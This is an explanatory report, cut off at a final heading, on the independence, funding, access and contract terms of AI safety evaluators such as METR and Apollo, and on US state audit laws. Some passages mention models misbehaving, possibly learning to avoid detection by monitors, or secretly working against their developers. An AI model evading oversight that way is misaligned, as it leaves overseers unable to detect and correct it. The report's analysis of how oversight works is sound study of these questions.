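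According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The objection has some force, because money can influence an evaluator even when it doesn't come from the company being evaluated. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic would lose money if a damaging report lowered their value. METR might then worry about the next donation as a paid evaluator worries about the next contract. Personal ties could matter too, since an evaluator may accept an explanation from a former colleague that it would question from a stranger.

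Donors can also push in the opposite direction. People who give to METR because they fear an AI catastrophe may be more impressed by a frightening result than by a reassuring one. The critics have identified a possible source of bias, but nobody can tell from a list of friends and donors whether it makes METR too kind to Anthropic or too harsh on everyone. A better test would be to have evaluators with different funders assess the same evidence about Anthropic and its competitors, without knowing which company it came from. Their judgements could then be compared with METR's published ones to see whether METR is consistently milder on Anthropic.

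Donations are also an unreliable way to fund a whole industry. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropy too unpredictable and too small for the amount of evaluation that governments and the public want. METR's commitments are large for a small nonprofit, but a small fraction of the $2 billion that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend.

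### Vals AI's investors and customers

Vals AI depends on investors and business customers instead of donors or a single AI developer. Selling tests to the users of AI models is closer to how rating agencies worked when investors paid them. A bank that chooses a model because of a flattering score suffers when the model makes mistakes, so it has a reason to pay for accurate tests. An evaluator with many such customers would lose income by being lenient, which makes F negative.

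However, these customers mostly pay to find out how well a model does their work. A law firm has little reason to spend money finding out whether the same model could help someone build a weapon. Vals AI's newer tests of frontier risks are therefore much less useful to its ordinary customers than a comparison of legal assistants.

Public findings are also hard to sell, because once one business has bought and published a result, every other business can read it for free. Vals AI's private test sets avoid this problem when a bank is choosing a supplier, but a warning about a dangerous model is most useful when everyone can see it.

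Investors also expect such a firm to grow. AI developers are tempting customers because they have large budgets and care a lot about their scores. If they provided most of an evaluator's income, it would face the same incentive as any other issuer-paid firm. Investors can create another conflict of interest, because a venture capital firm may own shares in both an evaluator and a company whose models the evaluator tests.

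### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every frontier AI company to admit outside evaluators on five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent. Frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
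2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, with only narrow limits on what they publish.
4. Companies shouldn't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that continues after they reach one.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, except to customers' sensitive data.

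Accenture seems to fail the first condition, since a joint business group and a joint product are hard to describe as anything but significant business. METR appears to meet it. Vals AI could meet it too, but if an investor owned part of both Vals AI and an AI developer, only a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest would apply.

The signatories object to payment that depends on the findings, but they don't ask companies to stop paying evaluators. No sensible company would write such a condition into a contract. In the earlier example, the evaluator receives its $2 million whatever it reports and still loses the customer by being blunt. The fourth condition addresses this by calling for funding that continues after unfavourable findings, but the signatories don't say where that money would come from.

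Having several evaluators could help by raising p, because a lenient report stands out beside an honest one on the same subject. This won't work if a company gives each evaluator a different subject, since biology specialists can't expose a weak report on hacking that they didn't work on. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, METR and Accenture, and is talking to other organisations, so outsiders should look at how much the evaluators' work overlaps as well as how many evaluators there are.

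The conditions are also voluntary, and a company could decide for itself which business counts as "significant". The signatories include Vals AI's chief executive, a founder of the insurance firm AIUC and the heads of several other organisations that could gain work if the conditions excluded large consultancies, though all signed in a personal capacity. Their interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, but a strict version would leave few evaluators to choose from, because many big consulting firms sell services built on frontier models.

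### Rules on equity

Owning shares in the company it evaluates can bias even an unpaid evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule from earlier work by Conrad Stosz and others, which would remove people from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company. They would also stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess.

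These rules are worth having because they are easy to check, but they exclude some of the few people qualified to do evaluations. Many people who know how to examine a frontier model learned at a frontier AI company, which paid them partly in shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell those shares for some time. A strict rule would keep them out of evaluations of their old employer for years. It would still let them evaluate a competitor, though their shares might give them a reason to be too harsh.

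A ban on direct ownership also misses other ways to profit. An evaluator's donors or close friends may own shares. A young evaluator may hope for a job at the company, which could be worth more than a small shareholding. Some companies could require evaluators to wait a year or two before taking such a job, but that would make evaluation a less attractive career, and the field is already short of experienced staff.

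### Putting a fund between the company and the evaluator

A pooled fund would collect money from AI companies and use it to choose and pay evaluators. This is the remedy proposed for AI that most resembles the system in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie suggested a voluntary version in July 2025. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period.

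Anthropic plans to spend at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is four times the top of their range. Some of that money is for building capacity rather than for evaluations themselves, but the plan suggests that a frontier AI company could afford to pay into such a fund. Getting the company to give up control over who does the work is harder.

A company could leave a voluntary fund after a critical report, or threaten to leave before one. Although the members compete for customers, they would all like quick evaluations and mild results, and a fund that depends on their contributions may start choosing lenient evaluators. The temptation to be lenient would then move from the evaluators to the fund.

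Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies pay, in advance and on a sliding scale. One public or independent body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A fund administrator would operate under that body but have separate governors, and neither AI companies nor evaluators would have a role in running it. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The administrator collects fees that reflect how much evaluation each company's systems need.
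2. Qualified evaluators bid for a job by submitting a detailed plan of what they will test and how.
3. A committee checks expertise, security and conflicts of interest before it compares prices. The company can object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays in stages as the evaluator completes the work, and the amount doesn't depend on the result.

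The proposal also sets aside money for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The body that approves evaluators would review a random sample of their work. In the inequality, the assignment process lowers F, the repeat evaluations and random reviews raise p, and the risk of losing approval raises L.

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, evaluators would get no bonus for accuracy. They would be paid for following their approved plan and having competent staff. This is probably unavoidable while the correct result of many AI evaluations is unknown. Paying more for each fault found would be worse, because it would give evaluators a reason to exaggerate. But payment for following a plan can produce a tidy report that misses the most important problem. An evaluator who notices something strange halfway through would have to document and justify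 a change of plan before pursuing it, and may not bother.

The fund also replaces many small conflicts of interest with one large one. If it becomes the only important buyer of evaluations, evaluators will try to please its committee. A committee that favours familiar methods could discourage unusual ones throughout the industry, whereas an evaluator today can look for a different customer or donor. Politicians could also pressure the fund by changing its fees or governors. Kalkar and her co-authors propose having a publicly accountable body approve the budget and publishing yearly audits. These measures should make misuse easier to see but won't stop a government that wants to weaken the fund.

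Most of these institutions don't exist yet, and creating them would take legislation. A company that wanted to reduce its influence over its evaluator sooner could copy part of Meta's arrangement for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board over six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and ending one early requires the consent of separate trustees.

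Anthropic could put several years of evaluation money into a similar trust and let its trustees choose the evaluators. It couldn't take the money back after a bad report, so F would be small at first. But the trust would still rely on Anthropic to top it up, as the Oversight Board's trust relies on Meta. As the money ran down, the trustees and evaluators would have more reason to worry about whether Anthropic would renew it.

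## How dependence on access limits an evaluator

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company's permission to see anything the public can't. The company decides which models, records and staff the evaluator may consult, how long the work lasts and often what the evaluator may publish. METR, for example, refuses AI companies' money, but its *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR access. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems between October 2025 and early November 2026. An outsider could have commented on the published reports, but not on an unreleased model or an internal monitoring system.

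### Why an unpaid evaluator might soften a report

For an unpaid evaluator, future access replaces future income in the earlier inequality. The prospect of future access can influence even people who don't care about money, because an evaluator that wants to reduce risk has a good reason to want it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blunt report is worth 1 unit to the public and a softened one 0.6. The evaluator hopes for four more visits, each of which would produce 1 unit, and expects a 90% chance of each visit if it softens the report and a 70% chance if it doesn't. Softening the report then preserves 0.8 expected units of future work (20% of 4) but loses 0.4 units now, so a conscientious evaluator might do it.

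But the evaluator will face the same choice on the next visit. If it softens the later reports too, they are worth only 0.6 units each, and the gain shrinks to 0.48, barely more than the loss from softening this one. If readers notice and trust the reports less, so that each is worth under 0.5, repeated softening does more harm than good, because the access it protects is worth too little.

This can happen without the company threatening anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one tells them.

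### Evidence from METR's work at OpenAI

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the text. METR (2026) noted in a footnote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

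Limited access also restricted what METR could conclude. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and told METR. But if a later model seemed to misbehave less, it might only have become better at avoiding detection. METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release test can't settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that worries about access can affect a report. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement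 they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the resulting report. The evaluators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. According to Reuters, they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

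This is stronger evidence than a critic's suspicion because the evaluators themselves describe the influence, but it doesn't show that they changed a conclusion. A company's comments can also lead to edits that make a report clearer or more accurate, and readers can't tell those edits from the cautious ones without seeing an earlier draft. The report still revealed the scale of the incident, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, so a damaging finding doesn't necessarily end an evaluator's access.

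### Negotiations over editorial control

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access to its internal systems and people. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

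Both companies were less generous in private talks, according to two people who described the talks to Reuters. As late as 5 October, these people said, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, fearing that trade secrets would reach competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether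 it had made major redactions.

OpenAI's description doesn't fit at least one earlier case. In July and August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested its internal monitoring system for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what it removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

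The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR itself reported two security incidents in August, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. One proposal in the talks was to have company staff watch embedded evaluators work. Another was to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. That might prevent some leaks, but it would leave the evaluator dependent on a single company's goodwill. METR's separation of its teams seems a better solution. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

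Some trade secrets are also safety information. A model's architecture (its basic design) is commercially valuable, but it can affect whether people can read the model's reasoning and notice a harmful plan. An evaluator that can't see the architecture may miss an important warning sign, and the company can honestly say that it withheld only a trade secret.

### The embedded arrangements compared

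Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced four pilot projects on 16 November. The table is based on the companies' and evaluators' own announcements, as quoted or summarised in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and the newsletter thezvi.

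| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Access | Redaction | Right to publish | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No end date reported | Office, company hardware and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow categories set in advance, and METR may dispute cuts publicly | Yes, without a company veto | The public |
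| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | The public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Saved versions of the model, with training, test and monitoring records from that run | Not reported | Detailed terms not reported | The public, under OpenAI's general plan |
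| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Not reported | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | The public, under OpenAI's general plan |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding and fixing unwanted behaviour during training | Not reported | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's platform | Not reported | Goodfire will publish some findings | OpenAI's researchers |

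METR has much broader access at Anthropic than any of the four evaluators has at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's six-person team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR can also investigate Anthropic's practices, whereas most of the evaluators' work at OpenAI concerns particular models, tests or training runs. The largest gap in METR's access is information about model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share this, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

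Goodfire's project is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. It may make those models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to a public check on the company.

METR's terms are also unusual among Anthropic's agreements. Anthropic is creating three levels of access, and METR is the only evaluator at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public.

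Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. Testing a new partner with a small project first is sensible, but it also gives the partner a reason to be agreeable when it has the least freedom to publish. Anthropic could reduce this problem by promising in advance to give more access and stronger publication rights to evaluators that do competent work and protect secrets, whatever they conclude.

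Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Unlike a bank with its examiners, Anthropic could choose its evaluators and send them away after a bad report.

### Whether OpenAI's pilots match Altman's promise

On the published terms, OpenAI's pilots don't provide employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo's team may talk to freely. If anyone else contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

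A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects readers from rumours, but a true and important account from an employee might never appear in the report.

The projects are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would cover less than the broad survey METR had proposed in October. METR can decide what to look for within one training run, but it can't choose a different run. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have never tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety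 claims or add evidence to them. Such assessments are useful, but an evaluator who starts from the company's claims can miss a danger the company never mentioned.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, welcomed the projects and praised the choice of evaluators. He mainly complained that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of an evaluator's team.

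OpenAI says embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. The company says it designed the rules with the evaluators' input to balance access against security and confidentiality. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but agreed not to hide data simply because it was unfavourable.

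These are good reasons for some limits, especially on material that would help a competitor or an attacker. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why the pilots fall so far short of Altman's promise, since Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier without any standard to follow. OpenAI also has reasons to fear publication that have little to do with trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state says showed a loss of control. An outside report on similar failures could help the state's lawyers.

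### The dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator's access also depends on whether employees feel safe talking to it. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he received no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

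Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes the letter in which the three researchers defended their conduct. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside communications with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of an article about new OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and, according to the letter, told an executive about it.

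OpenAI rejects this explanation of the dismissals. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond anything in their letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

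Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers may not know everything OpenAI found, and OpenAI has asked people to believe a serious accusation without publishing the evidence. Even if every dismissal was justified, other employees may now avoid evaluators because they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

The researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to thezvi. The list of approved staff in Apollo's agreement makes the rules clearer for the people on it, but it gives everyone else a reason to stay silent, including any employee who has noticed a problem the approved staff don't know about. Balesni was also unhappy with the negotiations. He says that in the week he left, evaluators were bargaining for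 small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more.

### Ties between evaluators and companies

Evaluators and the companies' safety staff often belong to the same social circle. In 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy made grants to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit in which METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president. These ties indirectly connect METR to a company it evaluates, but they aren't evidence that anyone influenced a METR report.

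People also move from evaluators to the companies they evaluate. Balesni, for example, worked at Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. This can help, because the company gains someone who understands what an evaluator needs to see. But it also takes experience away from the small field of evaluation, and the evaluator may have to negotiate with its former staff or judge their work.

Sharing a developer's view of the risks may bias an evaluator in a way that is harder to correct than friendship. An evaluator that helped invent a framework, as METR did with the developers' safeguard policies, may be good at finding breaches of it but slow to notice if the framework itself is wrong. If the companies' safety teams learned from the same papers as METR and worry about the same scenarios, METR's agreement with their conclusions is less reassuring than it seems.

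Keeping evaluators and safety staff apart would make some problems harder to find. Von Arx points out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and people who trust each other are more likely to mention something awkward. Instead of separating them, a company could admit a second evaluator with a different background, such as a specialist in industrial accidents or financial fraud, who might question practices that people in AI safety take for granted.

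### Whether limited access is better than refusal

METR defends working under imperfect terms. After its June evaluation, it said that evaluators and companies could learn how to run such reviews without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It also considers it reasonable for a company to share technical details on condition that the evaluator keeps them confidential. An evaluator that turned down every imperfect agreement would learn nothing from unreleased models and would have little practice if a company later offered better terms.

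The summer's work at OpenAI supports this defence. The monitoring review found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators haven't verified the fixes. The review probably made OpenAI's systems safer, even though the public saw only a summary.

But the public may take a narrow review as approval of the whole company. OpenAI has said that the November pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on independent assessment and other safety measures. A politician who hears that four respected organisations are working inside OpenAI may not ask which training run METR saw. The evaluators' reputations make the impression of approval more credible, though their reports may not support it.

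Refusal can also be useful when the company needs the evaluator. Altman and Amodei had made public promises that would have looked empty if no respected organisation had agreed to take part. Evaluators therefore had more bargaining power in autumn 2026 than in June. Anthropic's terms improved while it was under public pressure, although nobody outside the talks can say how much the pressure mattered.

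Whether an evaluator should accept limited access depends on its aim. If it wants to help a company fix a fault, a confidential report to the right engineers may be enough. If it wants to tell the public how dangerous the company's systems are, it should refuse any contract that stops it from describing the limits on its work, because leaving them out would give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

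### Contract terms that reveal constraints

A report without visible redactions tells readers little unless the evaluator was free to mention redactions. If the contract forbids that, a complete report and a heavily cut one can look the same. The following terms would help an outsider tell them apart:

1. The evaluator publishes the parts of the contract that cover access, redaction and publication. Readers then know which omissions it could have disclosed.
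2. The company may redact only categories of information agreed in advance. The evaluator marks each cut, names its category and says whether the cut weakens a conclusion. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to this, since METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.
3. The evaluator can list the models, records and people it asked for and didn't get. Apollo may report questions it couldn't assess, which gives readers some of this information.
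4. The company has a fixed time to check for confidential material and can't approve the conclusions. METR has asked developers to allow timely publication, because a warning about a model is much less useful a year after its release.
5. Employees can speak to the evaluator in private, and the company promises not to punish them for conversations within published rules. METR has also asked for private interviews.
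6. The agreement lasts for a minimum period, and the evaluator may announce if the company ends it early or reduces access. A company that reacted badly to a report would then have to do so in public.

None of these terms would reveal whether an evaluator softened a sentence before the company saw it, or how METR and Redwood's worry about deterring developers affected their wording. It could help to compare the evaluator's account of the evidence with one written by a second organisation bound by the same confidentiality rules, like the comparison suggested earlier as a test of METR's donors.

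## How regulation creates customers for auditors and governance consultancies

When a law requires an AI company to undergo an audit, the company has to hire an auditor, though it may still choose which one and pay them. Such a law creates customers for founders who sell audits or advice on passing them. Whether it makes AI safer depends on what it requires companies to buy.

### What a governance consultancy sells

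Governance consultants might begin a job with a risk assessment. They interview the client's engineers and managers, list the ways its AI systems could do serious harm, and find out who is supposed to prevent each one. They write policies to fill the gaps, such as a rule on who may stop a training run, and set up records that show whether staff follow them. Before an audit, they may check those records and have the client fix whatever the auditor would criticise.

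*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, suggests governance work that developers could take on: appointing a chief AI safety officer, having the board oversee catastrophic risks, and writing down how staff should escalate a serious incident.

Such paperwork can prevent accidents. A written agreement naming the person who confirms that a test computer has no internet connection might have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests at almost no cost. But a policy lowers risk only if people follow it when it is inconvenient, and the consultants have usually left by then. To test its advice, a consultancy could return after six months, stage a mock incident, and time how long staff take to reach someone with authority to shut the system down.

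Eric Ho's list of business ideas included both compliance audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought auditing would be the better business if the two split, because the testing would stay manual for some time. If he was right, a firm that offers both will find it easier to expand its auditing, which addresses the danger less directly.

### Why companies buy

Some companies buy audits or advice voluntarily, to find faults or to reassure their own customers. They can stop paying if the work is useless. But the companies with the worst practices are the least likely to invite an inspection.

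When the law requires audits, even reluctant companies have to buy them, but those companies mostly want a report that lets them carry on. By contrast, a company that courts could order to pay for damage done by its AI has a reason to care whether its precautions work, and so does an insurer that covers the damage.

### How a standard, an audit and an insurance policy fit together

The terms of insurance from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) depend on an audit of the customer's AI agent against AIUC's own standard, so the customer has a reason to fix any faults before buying a policy. If the agent later causes a loss that the policy covers, the insurer pays.

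An insurer has a reason to want honest audits because it may have to pay claims. An ordinary auditor who misses a fault may face no consequences, whereas an insurer that relied on the audit could lose millions. This incentive is weaker if the firm that writes the standard doesn't bear the losses. Underwriting firms often earn a commission by selling policies on behalf of larger insurers, which pay most of the claims.

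Insurance also deals better with common accidents than with catastrophes, because a policy has a maximum payout. The insurer's expected cost from a fault is

expected claim = p × min(D, M)

where p is the chance of an accident in a year, D is the damage and M is the maximum payout. In an example with invented numbers, M is $10 million. One fault has a 2% chance of causing $5 million of damage, so its expected claim is $100,000. Another has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. That is $1 million of expected damage, but the expected claim is only $1,000. The insurer gains 100 times as much from fixing the first fault, even though the second does ten times as much expected damage.

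A higher limit would help. If the policy had to cover $1 billion, the two faults would cost the insurer the same, although it might then refuse to sell the policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which could gain business from such a rule.

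### What each law makes companies buy

Several American laws now use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for an outside body that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. The table shows what each law requires of AI companies and, separately, how it affects the firms that might serve them.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | What AI companies must buy | Effect on auditors |
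|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | An annual audit from 2028, for large frontier developers | They need relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | Nothing | They can apply to become IVOs under criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September | Nothing | They must register by 2029 to sell certain audits |
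| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted, pilot starts in October 2027 | Nothing | Up to five can join the pilot as IVOs |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Annual audits for large developers and regular IVO assessments for very large ones | The Commerce Department would license IVOs |

Only Illinois has passed a law requiring AI developers to hire an auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts it with the otherwise similar laws in California and New York, which don't require one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but can make the auditor read documents on site and forbid it to take notes.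 Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Few companies meet both thresholds, so Illinois has created only a handful of valuable contracts. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. That leaves room for a new firm with both skills. But Latham & Watkins also tells developers who already comply with the California and New York laws that they needn't spend much more for over a year, so a new audit firm would need other income in the meantime.

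California's SB 813 creates a credential for independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no developer has to engage one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. The credential may still help an auditor win work, because a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system can consider an audit that followed a standard the state has identified. The audit doesn't decide the case.

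AB 1405 requires auditors to register before selling "covered" audits from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Covered audits check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so AB 1405 brings auditors new customers only if some other law requires the audit. Auditors must also pay a fee, publish their procedures, and keep the evidence behind their results for ten years.

In Connecticut, fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to seek verification. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a company whose model passes verification by an independent verification organisation (IVO) can use that as evidence when a private party sues for injury or property damage. It can do so only for risks the IVO checked with state approval, and it loses this option if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required correction. It also can't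 use the verification to defend itself against state enforcement.

Connecticut can also expel an IVO if a model it verified causes the harm that verification was meant to prevent, provided the failure reflects a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. Few auditors face a penalty tied so closely to real-world outcomes. But the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, about 15 months after it starts, which is probably too soon for such a failure to come to light.

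The federal proposal would create the most work. Kalkar and colleagues, who call it the FRONTIER AI Act, report that very large developers would need an IVO assessment every six months. BillTrack50 adds that large developers would need annual audits of their compliance with their own safety frameworks. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In Illinois the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

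LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees in July. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A federal law could also replace state duties. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule only if that rule also requires independent audits, so auditors would lose little from such a rule. They would lose more from a federal law that overrides the states without requiring audits.

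### Why a required audit can buy little safety

A thorough audit and a careless one both end in a signed report, and the company paying for it often can't tell which it got. Even a company that can tell may prefer the careless one. Leaving reputation aside, it gains from paying for a better audit only if

s × H > C

H is the expected harm that the better audit would prevent, s is the share of that harm the company would have to pay for, and C is the extra cost of that audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough audit costs $400,000 and a cursory one $80,000, so C is $320,000, and that the thorough audit would prevent $2 million of expected harm. If the company would have to pay for 10% of that harm, the thorough audit would save it $200,000, which is less than C, so it should choose the cursory one. It should choose the thorough audit if courts made it pay for 20%, because the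 saving would then be $400,000.

Liability can therefore make a mandate work better, unless a certificate also protects the company in court. If a cheap certificate protects the company as much as a good one, s falls and the company has less reason to pay for quality. Connecticut's conditions reduce this danger, but they depend on the state noticing which IVOs do poor work.

Cheap audits also turn into checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that a committee met and approved a risk assessment. Judging whether the assessment was any good takes experts and weeks of testing, and the company can dispute the result. Illinois's law allows for this because developers write the frameworks they have to follow. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe. But the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so an auditor could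 truthfully report that a company complied with a weak framework.

Auditing a company against its own published framework would still be useful. Outsiders should know if the company breaks its promises, and publishing the framework lets critics attack it for being weak. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which could reveal that the person in charge of safety has no power to delay a release.

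Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a check of what the company chose to show from an investigation that could catch it lying. They place the best current practice at the first level and say the top two aren't yet feasible. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Even with accreditation, a change to the model can make parts of a yearly report misleading within days or weeks.

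### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

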